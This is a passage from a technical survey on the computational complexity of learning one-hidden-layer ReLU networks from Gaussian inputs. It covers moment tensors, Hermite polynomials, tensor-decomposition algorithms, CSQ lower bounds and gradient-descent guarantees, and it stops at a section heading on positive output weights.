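# The computational complexity of learning small one-hidden-layer neural networks from Gaussian inputs

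## The learning problem and how its cost is measured

A one-hidden-layer neural network takes a list of d numbers, feeds it to k simple units called neurons, and returns a weighted sum of their outputs. It is a basic test case in computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can infer from examples and how much computation that takes. An algorithm receives random inputs together with the outputs of a network whose internal numbers it does not know, and it has to produce a rule that predicts the outputs for fresh inputs. A modest number of examples contains enough information to do this, but the amount of computation needed depends mainly on whether the weighted sum only adds the neurons' outputs or also subtracts some of them. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) and *Polynomial Learning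 of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) give algorithms for sums that only add, with running times that are a fixed polynomial in all the relevant quantities. Nobody has found such an algorithm for sums that also subtract.

### The network and its inputs

Each neuron applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

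f(x) = a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k·x).

Here x is the input, a vector of d numbers. Neuron i depends only on the component of x along the hidden weight vector w_i, and the output weight a_i multiplies that neuron's output in the sum. "Positive weights" means that every a_i is at least zero, and "mixed signs" means that some are positive and some negative. We can assume that every w_i has length one, because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c. For example, a hidden vector of length 3 with output weight 2 gives the same function as a unit vector in the same direction with output weight 6.

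In some versions of the problem, each neuron has a bias, a constant b_i added before the ReLU, so the neuron computes ReLU(w_i·x + b_i). A bias moves the neuron's kink away from the origin and makes learning noticeably harder. Biases are zero unless stated otherwise.

Each input x is drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, so its d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is rotationally symmetric, so w·x is a standard normal variable for any unit vector w. The network's output depends on x only through its projection onto the span of w_1, …, w_k, called the hidden subspace, which has at most k dimensions regardless of d.

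### Predicting well and recovering the parameters

The usual goal is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. With high probability over the random examples, the algorithm must output a function h whose L2 error, or root-mean-square error, is at most ε. This error is the square root of the average of (h(x) − f(x))² over fresh Gaussian inputs. Papers differ on whether ε bounds the error or its square. Zheng bounds the square, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε there is polynomial in 1/ε² here, so it is still polynomial in 1/ε.

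The labels may also be noisy. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) models each label as f(x) plus an independent random error with mean zero. The definition does not require h to be a network. A learner that outputs a network of the same class as f is called a proper learner.

A more ambitious goal is to recover the parameters themselves. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) notes that recovery is harder than good prediction and implies it. Sometimes recovery is impossible. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gives the example of two neurons that share a hidden vector, where the labels depend only on the sum of their output weights. Large biases can also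 prevent recovery. Given N examples and a bias far above √(log N), the neuron's argument is almost certainly positive on every example, so the neuron can't be distinguished from a linear function. If there are several such neurons, the data determine only the sum of their linear functions, as Awasthi and colleagues point out. A neuron with a very negative bias instead outputs zero on practically every example.

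Different hidden vectors can give the same function even when all the directions are distinct and there are no biases. For example, three unit vectors w_1, w_2 and w_3 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, replacing each vector by its opposite changes the sum of the three neurons by (w_1 + w_2 + w_3)·x, which is zero. The two networks compute the same function with no hidden vector in common, so a learner that only has to predict may return either.

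### Examples are cheap, time is not

Sample complexity counts the examples an algorithm needs, and running time counts its elementary steps. A brute-force argument shows how much the two can differ. It assumes that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1.

Changing a hidden vector from u to v changes the neuron's output by at most the distance between u and v, in L2 error, because ReLU never changes faster than its argument. So if every hidden vector moves by at most r, the network's output moves by at most r. A grid of (1 + 2/r)^d points is enough to put every point of the unit ball in d dimensions within r of a grid point. Taking every choice of k grid points, along with output weights from a similar grid, gives a finite list of candidate networks, at least one of which is close to the true one. For d = 100, k = 5 and r = 0.05, there are about 41⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁰⁶,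 choices of hidden vectors alone.

The algorithm then tests every candidate on the same batch of examples and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Estimating one candidate's squared error to within about ε², with failure probability δ, takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε⁴ examples. With N candidates, δ only needs to be somewhat smaller than 1/N, so the number of examples depends on N only through its logarithm. For N = 10⁸⁰⁶, the natural logarithm is about 1,860. In general, the number of examples is polynomial, growing like dk·log(1/ε)/ε⁴ up to constants. The running time, however, grows with N itself, and no computer could test 10⁸⁰⁶ networks.

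That leaves much room for better algorithms, whose running times fall into a few types. A polynomial bound is a fixed power of the parameters. The best kind of result here is fully polynomial, meaning that the bound is one fixed polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. In a quasi-polynomial bound, the exponent grows with the logarithm of a parameter, as in k^(log k). A fixed-parameter bound, as Chen and colleagues use the term, is a fixed polynomial in d multiplied by some function, possibly very large, of the other parameters. An exponential bound has a parameter in the exponent. The bound d^k is exponential in k. For any fixed k it is polynomial in d, but the degree rises with every added neuron. For d = 1,000, the step counts compare as follows.

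| Running time | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dk)², polynomial | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| k^(log₂ k), quasi-polynomial | 2 × 10³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2^k · d², fixed-parameter | 10⁹ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰⁷ |
| d^k, exponential in k | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30,000 years to perform 10³⁰, so a running time of d^k is impractical at ten neurons. The quasi-polynomial bound is smaller than the polynomial one for small k but exceeds it before k reaches 100. The fixed-parameter bound is manageable for narrow networks and has an advantage when d grows, since doubling d multiplies it by 4 but multiplies d^k by 2^k. The same distinctions apply to 1/ε, so an algorithm can be polynomial in k and still be too slow to use at high accuracy.

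### What the error is measured against

Whether an error of 0.01 is small depends on the size of f. When the output weights are positive, their sum b determines that size up to a constant factor. The average of f is exactly b/√(2π), about 0.40b, and its root-mean-square size is at most b/√2, about 0.71b. Since the root-mean-square size is at least the average, it lies between 0.40b and 0.71b whatever the directions are. Asking for an error of ε times the size of f is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as asking for ε times b. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the average label to estimate b from a constant number of examples, divide the labels by that estimate, and multiply the final prediction by it, so the learner doesn't need to know the scale in advance.

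Mixed signs spoil this, because large neurons can cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give a three-neuron example:

F(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x),

where u and v are unit vectors separated by a small angle θ. (The third neuron's vector does not have length one, but its length can go into the output weight as before.) If u·x and v·x are both positive, the first two terms add up to (u + v)·x and the third removes it. If both are negative, all three terms vanish. Only when the two have opposite signs is anything left over, and a short calculation shows that the remainder is the smaller of |u·x| and |v·x|.

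Opposite signs occur with probability θ/π. At θ = 0.01 that is about one input in 314, and even there the output is small, because u·x and v·x must both be close to zero. The root-mean-square size of F is roughly θ^(3/2)/√(6π), or 0.00023, even though the absolute values of the output weights sum to about 4. With a hundred examples, a learner will most likely get only zero outputs. The constant prediction h = 0 fits these perfectly, but its error relative to the size of F is 100 per cent. Doing better requires at least one example from the thin wedge where F is nonzero, and the number of examples needed to get one grows without limit as θ shrinks, even with d and k fixed.

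No algorithm can guarantee a small relative error in this situation, however long it runs. For mixed signs, Diakonikolas and Kane instead assume that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1 and require an error of at most ε on that scale. The hard case then becomes easy, because after division by 4, F is so small that predicting zero is already accurate. Chen and colleagues handle the same difficulty by bounding how steeply the network's output can change. They remark that positive weights need no such bound, since without cancellation a network that is small on average cannot have sharp spikes.

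### Splitting off the linear part

A simple identity does a lot of work in this subject:

ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2.

For positive t the two halves add up to t, and for negative t they cancel. Applied to every neuron, the identity splits a bias-free network into a linear function and a weighted sum of absolute values,

f(x) = g·x + ½ (a_1 |w_1·x| + … + a_k |w_k·x|), with g = ½ (a_1 w_1 + … + a_k w_k).

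The vector g is easy to find because it equals the average of the label times the input. The absolute-value terms are the same at x and −x, so they contribute nothing to that average. The learner estimates g and subtracts g·x from every label, which leaves only the absolute-value terms. These do not change when w_i becomes −w_i, so it is enough to find each direction up to sign. The learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues works this way and outputs a linear function plus at most k absolute-value terms. Only g depends on the signs of the w_i, and it is zero for the three vectors at 120 degrees.

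### Hermite polynomials

Ordinary powers of a Gaussian variable overlap: t² and t⁴, for instance, are strongly correlated. Hermite polynomials are the powers with the overlap removed. The first few are

- He_0(t) = 1
- He_1(t) = t
- He_2(t) = t² − 1
- He_3(t) = t³ − 3t
- He_4(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3

and each one follows from its predecessor: multiply by t and subtract the derivative. If t is a standard normal variable, the average of He_m(t)·He_n(t) is zero whenever m and n differ, and it is m! when they agree. Dividing He_m by √(m!) gives a normalised version h_m with mean square 1. The h_m act as perpendicular axes in the space of functions, much as sines and cosines do in a Fourier series, and any function with finite mean square is a sum of them. The coefficient of h_m is just the average of the function times h_m.

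For ReLU these coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.282, 0 and −0.081 in degrees 0 to 4. Every odd coefficient beyond the first is zero because, in the identity above, t/2 contributes only to degree 1 and |t|/2, being symmetric, contributes only to even degrees. The squares of these five coefficients sum to 0.495, and the mean square of ReLU is 0.5, so a polynomial of degree 4 captures 99 per cent of it. The remaining even-degree coefficients shrink slowly, like m^(−5/4), but are never zero, so every even degree carries some information about the hidden vectors.

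In d dimensions, the Hermite polynomials of degree m form an array with m indices, called the Hermite tensor. For degree 2, it is the matrix x xᵀ − I, up to a constant. Averaging the label times the Hermite tensor gives a moment tensor, which is a weighted sum of tensor powers of the hidden vectors. Many algorithms try to recover the hidden vectors from this moment tensor.

### Algorithms that use only correlations

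A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm accesses the data through queries instead of individual examples. In each query, it submits a function q of the input x, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It receives a number within τ of the average of y·q(x), where y is the label.

The mean of n random examples fluctuates by about 1/√n, so answering a query to within tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A method that needs tolerance d^(−k) therefore needs on the order of d^(2k) examples. General statistical queries allow any function of x and y together, such as whether |y| exceeds some threshold.

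The correlational model matters because gradient descent on squared loss fits inside it. Let h_θ be the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ. The gradient of the average of (h_θ(x) − y)² is

2·E[h_θ(x) ∇h_θ(x)] − 2·E[y ∇h_θ(x)],

where E stands for the average over examples and ∇ for the derivative with respect to θ. The first term involves no labels, so anyone who knows that the inputs are Gaussian can compute it. Each coordinate of the second is the average of the label times a function of the input, which is a correlational query once rescaled. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, spell this out, and any lower bound on CSQ algorithms therefore applies to gradient descent with accurately estimated gradients, whatever model it trains. They add a caveat. Stochastic gradient descent,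 which updates on one example at a time, is not a statistical query algorithm, and in principle a suitably contrived version can imitate any polynomial-time learner. Lower bounds for CSQ algorithms do not cover it.

### Why the inputs are Gaussian

If an adversary may choose the inputs, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two neurons, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved that, for every constant k ≥ 2, it is NP-hard to find a bias-free network with k neurons that exactly fits a list of labelled inputs, even when such a network is guaranteed to exist. The problem stays hard when the network behind the labels has only positive weights and the algorithm may use negative ones. *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (2018) contains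 a separate proof for k = 2.

Allowing some error makes learning only somewhat easier. For inputs and hidden vectors of length at most 1, Goel and colleagues show that learning to average squared error ε still takes time exponential in roughly 1/ε, assuming a standard strengthening of P ≠ NP. These results concern proper learning, where the output must be a k-neuron network. Hardness results for learners that may output any function rest on other assumptions.

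When k = 1 and the labels are exact, the problem can be solved in polynomial time even in the worst case. Each positive label y gives the equation w·x = y, each zero label gives the inequality w·x ≤ 0, and linear programming solves the resulting system. But if the labels are inconsistent, finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU.

The hard instances depend on carefully placed inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian, an adversary can choose only the network. Nearly all the algorithms also rely on the Gaussian's symmetry and on Hermite polynomials. Real data are not Gaussian, so an algorithm for this setting may not work elsewhere. The lower bounds apply more broadly, because a method that provably fails on Gaussian inputs cannot work for every distribution.

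### The single neuron

The baseline is learning one neuron from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Without a bias, about half the labels are positive. Each positive label gives a linear equation in w, and d of these equations determine w, so roughly 2d examples are enough to find w by solving one linear system. Gradient descent also learns the neuron in polynomial time, a result that *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) credits to Soltanolkotabi. Solving a linear system still works when the bias is negative, but positive labels are rarer. At b = −3 the neuron is active on about one input in 740, so the learner needs about 740 examples for each equation.

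In the agnostic setting, where labels can be arbitrary, the learner's error is compared with opt, the smallest mean squared error that any single ReLU achieves on the data. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) summarises the known results. Reaching error opt + ε is computationally hard even for Gaussian inputs. Polynomial-time algorithms can reach a constant multiple of opt, plus ε, for Gaussian inputs and ReLUs with any bias, but they cannot do so for arbitrary inputs.

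Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, found the first such algorithm for arbitrary bias and proved that no efficient CSQ algorithm can match it. Their one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong for CSQ algorithms. A neuron has a very negative bias, so it is active with only a tiny probability p, and the noise adds a minute constant to the label wherever x is negative. This noise barely changes the squared error, because squaring a minute number makes it much smaller. But it has a much larger effect on the label's correlation with x, where the neuron contributes p and the noise contributes about √p in the opposite direction, up to logarithmic factors. If p is one in a million, the noise outweighs the neuron by a factor in the hundreds or so, and a gradient step can go the wrong way.

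Guo and Vijayaraghavan get around this by first discarding every example whose label is below a threshold, then finding the direction in which the remaining inputs vary most. This direction is a rough estimate of w, which they refine with a reweighted form of gradient descent. The filtering step tests whether the label is large, which no correlational query can do.

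## Finding the neurons from averages of the data, when they are well separated

With one neuron, every positive label gives a linear equation for the hidden weight vector. With k neurons, a label is the sum of the outputs of the active neurons, and which neurons are active is unknown. Averaging over many examples avoids this problem. The average of the label times a suitable polynomial of the input is a simple expression in the hidden weight vectors and the output weights, and linear algebra can often recover these vectors and weights from it. The first polynomial-time algorithms for these networks recovered the parameters this way, but they require the hidden weight vectors to point in clearly different directions.

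### The moment identity

For a vector w, let w^(⊗m) be the array with m indices whose entries are all the products of m coordinates of w. For m = 2 this is the matrix wwᵀ. Let H_m(x) be the Hermite tensor of order m, scaled so that multiplying it by w^(⊗m) entry by entry and summing gives h_m(w·x) for any unit vector w. Then for Gaussian inputs

E[f(x) H_m(x)] = c_m (a_1 w_1^(⊗m) + … + a_k w_k^(⊗m)),

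where c_m is the ReLU's Hermite coefficient of degree m.

Both sides are sums over neurons, so it is enough to check one neuron. ReLU(w·x) is the sum of c_n h_n(w·x) over all degrees n. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, so the terms with n ≠ m average to zero when multiplied by H_m(x). In the remaining term, the average of h_m(w·x)·H_m(x) is w^(⊗m). Independent noise with mean zero also averages out, so the identity holds for noisy labels too.

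Diakonikolas and Kane compute c_m by integrating by parts twice. Let g be the density of a standard normal variable. The derivative of h_(m−1)(t)·g(t) is −√m·h_m(t)·g(t), so each integration lowers the degree of the Hermite polynomial by one and moves a derivative onto the ReLU. The first derivative of the ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and the second is a unit spike at the kink. Integrating against a spike at zero just evaluates the rest of the integrand there, so for m ≥ 2

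c_m = h_(m−2)(0) / √(2π m(m−1)).

This formula explains the pattern of coefficients given earlier. Those of odd degree above 1 are zero because odd Hermite polynomials vanish at zero. For even m, h_(m−2)(0) shrinks like m^(−1/4) and the denominator grows like m, so the coefficients shrink like m^(−5/4). Their signs alternate, and the next two nonzero coefficients after c_4 are c_6 = 0.045 and c_8 = −0.030.

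### What a moment tensor costs

A tensor of order m has d^m entries. Permuting the indices does not change an entry, so about d^m/m! entries are distinct when d is much larger than m. For d = 100, there are 5,050 distinct entries at order 2, 4.4 million at order 4 and 1.6 billion at order 6.

The obvious estimate is the mean of y·H_m(x) over N examples. The error in each entry falls like 1/√N, and the squared errors add up over the entries. Diakonikolas and Kane show that reaching a total error of δ takes about (d+m choose m)/δ² examples, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the labels and the failure probability. Updating every entry for every example takes on the order of d^(2m) steps.

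The learner also has to divide by c_m, which magnifies the error and multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/c_m², or about 13 at order 2 and 150 at order 4. With d = 100 and one neuron, estimating w^(⊗4) to within 0.1 by this method takes tens of billions of examples. The number of examples is polynomial in d for any fixed order, but it grows as d raised to a multiple of k when the order must grow with k.

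### Two neurons at order 2

Suppose that two neurons have output weight 1 and hidden weight vectors w_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and w_2 = (0.8, −0.6), with all further coordinates zero. At order 2 the moment identity becomes

E[y (xxᵀ − I)] = (w_1w_1ᵀ + w_2w_2ᵀ)/√(2π).

We write M for the sum in brackets. The first two diagonal entries of M are 1.28 and 0.72, and all its other entries are zero. We can therefore tell from M that the output depends only on the first two coordinates. In general, if the hidden weight vectors are linearly independent, M has k nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the hidden subspace.

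However, M does not determine the neurons within that subspace. A network with neurons along the two coordinate axes and output weights 1.28 and 0.72 has the same M as the original network. The two networks differ at order 4, where the first entry of the tensor sum is 2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.82 for the original network and 1.28 for the other. Order 3 can't be used for the ReLU because c_3 is zero. Otherwise it would normally be enough and would take less computation.

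### Taking the tensor apart

Choose a vector u and contract the order-4 tensor with it twice, that is, multiply along two of the indices by u and sum. The result is a matrix

Q = a_1 (w_1·u)² w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k (w_k·u)² w_kw_kᵀ.

Q and M combine the same matrices w_iw_iᵀ with different coefficients. If W is the matrix with columns w_i, A the diagonal matrix of output weights and D the diagonal matrix of the numbers (w_i·u)², then M = WAWᵀ and Q = WADWᵀ. Working within the hidden subspace, where M is invertible,

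QM⁻¹ = WDW⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the hidden weight vectors. The output weights have cancelled, so their signs make no difference to this step.

In the example, u = (1, 1) gives (w_1·u)² = 1.96 and (w_2·u)² = 0.04. The matrix QM⁻¹ has rows (1, 1.28) and (0.72, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.96 and 0.04, and the corresponding eigenvectors are multiples of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The eigenvalues must differ, since otherwise the eigenvectors are not unique. With u = (1, 0), both eigenvalues would be 0.64 and the method would fail, but a random u gives different eigenvalues with probability 1. Jennrich's algorithm, a standard method from 1970, uses this idea and takes both matrices from a single tensor.

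An eigenvector gives a direction only up to sign. Once the directions are known, M gives linear equations for the output weights. The average of y·x equals ½(a_1w_1 + … + a_kw_k), and when the w_i are linearly independent, only one choice of signs fits this average.

### Why nearby neurons are expensive

The argument so far assumes exact averages. When the averages are estimated, inverting M amplifies their errors, especially if the hidden weight vectors are close to linearly dependent. The usual measure of how close they are is the condition number κ of W, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. These singular values are the largest and smallest lengths of z_1w_1 + … + z_kw_k over all coefficients whose squares sum to 1. Perpendicular unit vectors have κ = 1, and linearly dependent vectors have κ = ∞.

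For two unit vectors at an angle φ, κ is cot(φ/2), which is 1.33 in the example, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. When both output weights are 1, the smaller nonzero eigenvalue of M is 1 − cos φ, or about φ²/2. If the estimation error is not below this value, the data look as though they came from a single neuron. Since the error falls like 1/√N, the number of examples N must grow like 1/φ⁴, so 1 degree requires about 10,000 times as many examples as 10 degrees. When the output weights are 1 and −1, the eigenvalues are sin φ and −sin φ, so all of M shrinks as the neurons approach each other, because they nearly cancel.

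Awasthi and colleagues use a general guarantee for Jennrich's algorithm that covers such errors. The algorithm recovers every term to accuracy ε if the error in each entry of the tensor is below a polynomial in ε divided by a polynomial in κ and the dimensions of the tensor. The guarantee also requires that no two vectors along one index be almost parallel. The time and samples needed are therefore polynomial in κ, but κ has no upper bound in terms of d and k.

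*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* proves that the number of examples and the time needed to recover the parameters must both grow at least linearly with κ. Prediction can be accurate without separating nearby neurons. For example, if two neurons with output weight 1 are 1 degree apart, one neuron halfway between them with output weight 2 predicts their sum to within an L2 error of 0.0175. The learners for positive output weights in the next two sections don't need to separate such pairs.

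### The first tensor algorithms

*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) gave an early polynomial-time guarantee of this kind. It allows any input distribution with a known, smooth density, and multiplies the label by a tensor built from the density's third derivatives, which for Gaussian inputs is the order-3 Hermite tensor. After changing coordinates to make the components perpendicular, the algorithm finds each one by power iteration, which repeatedly contracts the tensor twice with the current guess and rescales the result to length one. It then finds the biases with a Fourier method and the output weights by linear regression.

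Their theorem does not apply to the ReLU, because it requires an activation function σ that satisfies σ(t) = 1 − σ(−t), as the sigmoid does, and has a nonzero third-order coefficient. The number of examples must also grow like d³, since the method estimates a full d × d × d tensor.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, removed both obstacles. For the ReLU, they contract the order-4 tensor once with a random vector, which leaves an order-3 tensor with nonzero coefficients. To use fewer examples, they first estimate the hidden subspace from the order-2 matrix and project the inputs onto it. The tensor they decompose is then k × k × k, so for d = 1,000 and k = 5 it has 125 entries instead of a billion. Finding the subspace takes a number of examples linear in d, up to logarithmic factors, and the total number of examples grows with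 d at the same rate.

In simulations with k = 5 and d between 10 and 100, Zhong and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for reliable recovery was roughly proportional to d. They used the squared ReLU because the gradient descent that follows their tensor step requires a smooth activation function.

### Exact recovery from several outputs

*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* studies networks that return a vector of outputs, each a different weighted sum of the same k neurons. If the neurons' output weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least k outputs, then each neuron equals some linear combination of the outputs. These combinations aren't given to the learner, but it can recognise them from the inputs on which they are zero.

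The algorithm first finds approximate hidden weight vectors, for instance by tensor decomposition. These are accurate enough to identify the examples on which neuron i is inactive. With high probability, neuron i's output is, up to scaling, the only linear combination of the network's outputs that is zero on all of those examples. Solving the linear equations for this condition gives the neuron's exact output on every example, and from that its hidden weight vector. With noiseless labels, the algorithm recovers the parameters exactly, and its running time does not depend on a target accuracy. With independent mean-zero noise, it recovers them to accuracy ε in polynomial time.

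This helps little with the single-output networks considered here. The variant for fewer outputs than neurons takes time κ^O(k) and requires that no neuron's output weights be a positive multiple of another's. With one output, any two weights of the same sign are positive multiples of each other, so the condition allows at most one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight.

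### Biases and mixed signs

Awasthi and colleagues allow both biases and mixed signs. A bias b_i moves the spike in the second derivative from 0 to −b_i, so neuron i enters the order-m tensor with a coefficient proportional to He_(m−2)(−b_i)·exp(−b_i²/2). Odd orders above 1 now provide information about the neurons, but a neuron's coefficient can be zero at an even order. For example, He_2(t) = t² − 1 is zero at t = ±1, so a neuron with bias 1 or −1 does not appear in the order-4 tensor.

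They solve this by decomposing two tensors of consecutive orders. They prove that He_k(t) and He_(k+1)(t) cannot both be smaller than √(k!/2) in absolute value, so every neuron with a moderate bias appears clearly in at least one of the tensors. When the hidden weight vectors are linearly independent, orders 3 and 4 are enough. The algorithm merges the two lists of directions and removes duplicates. Dividing a neuron's coefficient at order 3 by its coefficient at order 2 gives −b_i, and the order-2 coefficient then gives a_i.

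The factor exp(−b_i²/2) makes neurons with large biases hard to detect, so the theorem guarantees recovery only of neurons with biases up to about the square root of a logarithm of the problem's parameters. The sum of the remaining neurons is close to a linear function plus a constant, which the algorithm fits by regression. Two ReLUs can represent such a function, so the output is a network with at most k + 2 neurons.

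A variant of the algorithm also handles some networks with more neurons than input dimensions. It treats each w_i^(⊗2) as a vector with d² coordinates, and these longer vectors can be linearly independent even when the w_i are not. The three vectors at 120 degrees are an example, though the algorithm can find their directions only up to sign. Awasthi and colleagues show that after adding a small random perturbation to the hidden weight vectors, the longer vectors are linearly independent for k up to 0.99 times (d+1 choose 2), or about 5,000 neurons for d = 100. Higher powers allow more neurons, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the power. In a worst-case network, the longer vectors may still be linearly dependent for every power small enough to be practical.

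### Gradient descent as tensor decomposition

Practitioners train networks by gradient descent on the squared error, and the moment identity shows what this has to do with tensors. Let a'_i and w'_i be the parameters of the network in training, with each w'_i of length one. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, prove that its expected squared error is, up to a constant due to noise,

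Σ_m c_m² ‖(a_1w_1^(⊗m) + … + a_kw_k^(⊗m)) − (a'_1w'_1^(⊗m) + … + a'_kw'_k^(⊗m))‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. Training thus tries to match the tensors of every order at once, and it can get stuck. In the experiments of Ge and colleagues, the error stayed above zero even with noiseless labels and fresh examples at every step.

They then designed a different objective that uses only order 4. One term penalises two trained vectors that overlap with the same true neuron, a second rewards each trained vector for aligning with a single neuron, and a third keeps the lengths near 1. They proved that when the hidden weight vectors are perpendicular, every local minimum gives the true directions up to order and sign, so stochastic gradient descent finds them in polynomial time. A change of coordinates extends the result to linearly independent vectors. The proof requires positive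 output weights of similar size, because a negative weight would turn the penalty in the first term into a reward.

Another approach keeps the ordinary squared error and starts gradient descent close to the true weights. Zhong and colleagues start from their tensor estimate and show that, for smooth activation functions, each gradient step shrinks the error by a constant factor. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the error also shrinks by a constant factor per step for the ReLU, with noisy labels and all output weights equal to 1, until it reaches a floor set by the number of examples. Its analysis also lets the algorithm reuse the same examples at every step, whereas Zhong and colleagues need fresh ones.

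These bounds depend on a second measure of conditioning, λ, which is the product of all k singular values of W divided by the kth power of the smallest. λ can be large even when κ is small. If half of the singular values are twice as large as the rest, then κ is 2 but λ is 2^(k/2), about a million for k = 40. A bound polynomial in λ can therefore be exponential in k.

The bounds also require far more examples than small experiments have needed. Zhang and colleagues' bound is on the order of λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹d examples, times other factors. For k = 5 and singular values ranging from 1 to 2, that is at least 3 × 10¹⁰ times d, yet in their simulation with d = 10, gradient descent succeeded with 5,000 examples. Although bad local minima exist, it succeeded from a random start as well as from the tensor estimate, with the random start slower at first. Zhong and colleagues also saw convergence from random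 hidden weight vectors when the output weights were known, but not when both layers started at random.

The table gives the conditions and the number of examples for each method. Every method assumes that the hidden weight vectors are well-conditioned. Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of W, and ε is the accuracy of the parameters, except in the first row, where it is the L2 prediction error.

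| Method | Activation | Output weights | Examples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janzamin and colleagues | sigmoid type, with biases | nonzero | (kd³/ε²)·s_max²/s_min⁶, main factors |
| Zhong and colleagues, tensor step | ReLU and others | nonzero, mixed signs | d·poly(k, κ)/ε² |
| Zhong and colleagues, with gradient descent | smooth, such as squared ReLU | nonzero, mixed signs | d·log(1/ε)·poly(k, λ) |
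| Ge and colleagues | ReLU and others | positive, similar sizes | poly(d, 1/ε) |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | all equal to 1 | d·poly(k, κ, λ)/ε² |
| *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* | ReLU and others | at least k outputs | poly(d, κ, number of outputs), exact without noise |
| Awasthi and colleagues | ReLU with biases | nonzero, mixed signs | poly(d, k, 1/ε, 1/s_min) |

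### Stochastic gradient descent on perpendicular neurons

Gradient descent can succeed from a random start, without a special objective, when the hidden weight vectors are perpendicular, which is the best-conditioned case. Ge and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Li and Yuan that stochastic gradient descent recovers the parameters when the hidden weight matrix is close to the identity, which makes the weight vectors nearly perpendicular.

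Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analyse exactly perpendicular neurons with positive output weights of very different sizes. They train both layers together on the ordinary squared error, with one fresh example per step. Their activation function must be even, and its lowest nonzero Hermite degree, the information exponent p, must be above 2. If the squares of the output weights sum to 1 and the smallest weight is a_min, the number of steps, and so of examples, is about

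d^(p−1)·poly(k)/a_min².

For p = 4 this grows like d³. The trained network needs only a logarithmic factor more neurons than k, but k must be at most a small power of d.

The power of d comes from the start of training. A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given neuron. The gradient towards that neuron is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p − 1, so the overlap grows very slowly at first. The length of this slow phase is proportional to d^(p/2−1)/a_i divided by the step size, and the step size must be about d^(−p/2) to limit the noise from single examples. Once the overlap is large enough, the trained neuron abruptly aligns with its target. That target then no longer contributes to the squared error, so it stops attracting the other trained neurons.

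Neurons with large output weights are learned first. If the ith output weight is proportional to i^(−β) with β above 1/2, the waiting times grow like i^β, and the many abrupt drops in error combine so that the total error falls smoothly as a power of the training time. Ren and colleagues contrast their polynomial bound with earlier bounds that grow exponentially with the ratio of the largest output weight to the smallest.

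The theorem does not cover the ReLU, whose Hermite expansion has terms of degree 1 and 2. The learner can subtract the linear part, but the degree-2 term remains. For perpendicular neurons with equal output weights, M is the same in every direction of the hidden subspace, so this term pulls the trained neurons into the subspace but not toward any particular target neuron. Ren and colleagues rely on the absence of a degree-2 term to prove that the network learns each neuron almost independently of the others.

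## Positive output weights: from exponential to quasi-polynomial time in the number of neurons

The tensor methods of the previous section become slow when hidden weight vectors are close to linearly dependent, because they have to distinguish the neurons. A learner that only has to predict the network's output can avoid this if the output weights are positive. Three algorithms from 2020 to 2024 learn every network with positive output weights, regardless of its hidden weight vectors. Their running times are all polynomial in d but superpolynomial in k or 1/ε.

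To keep the formulas short, we assume that the output weights sum to 1, which the learner can arrange approximately by rescaling the labels.

### Why positive weights cannot hide a neuron

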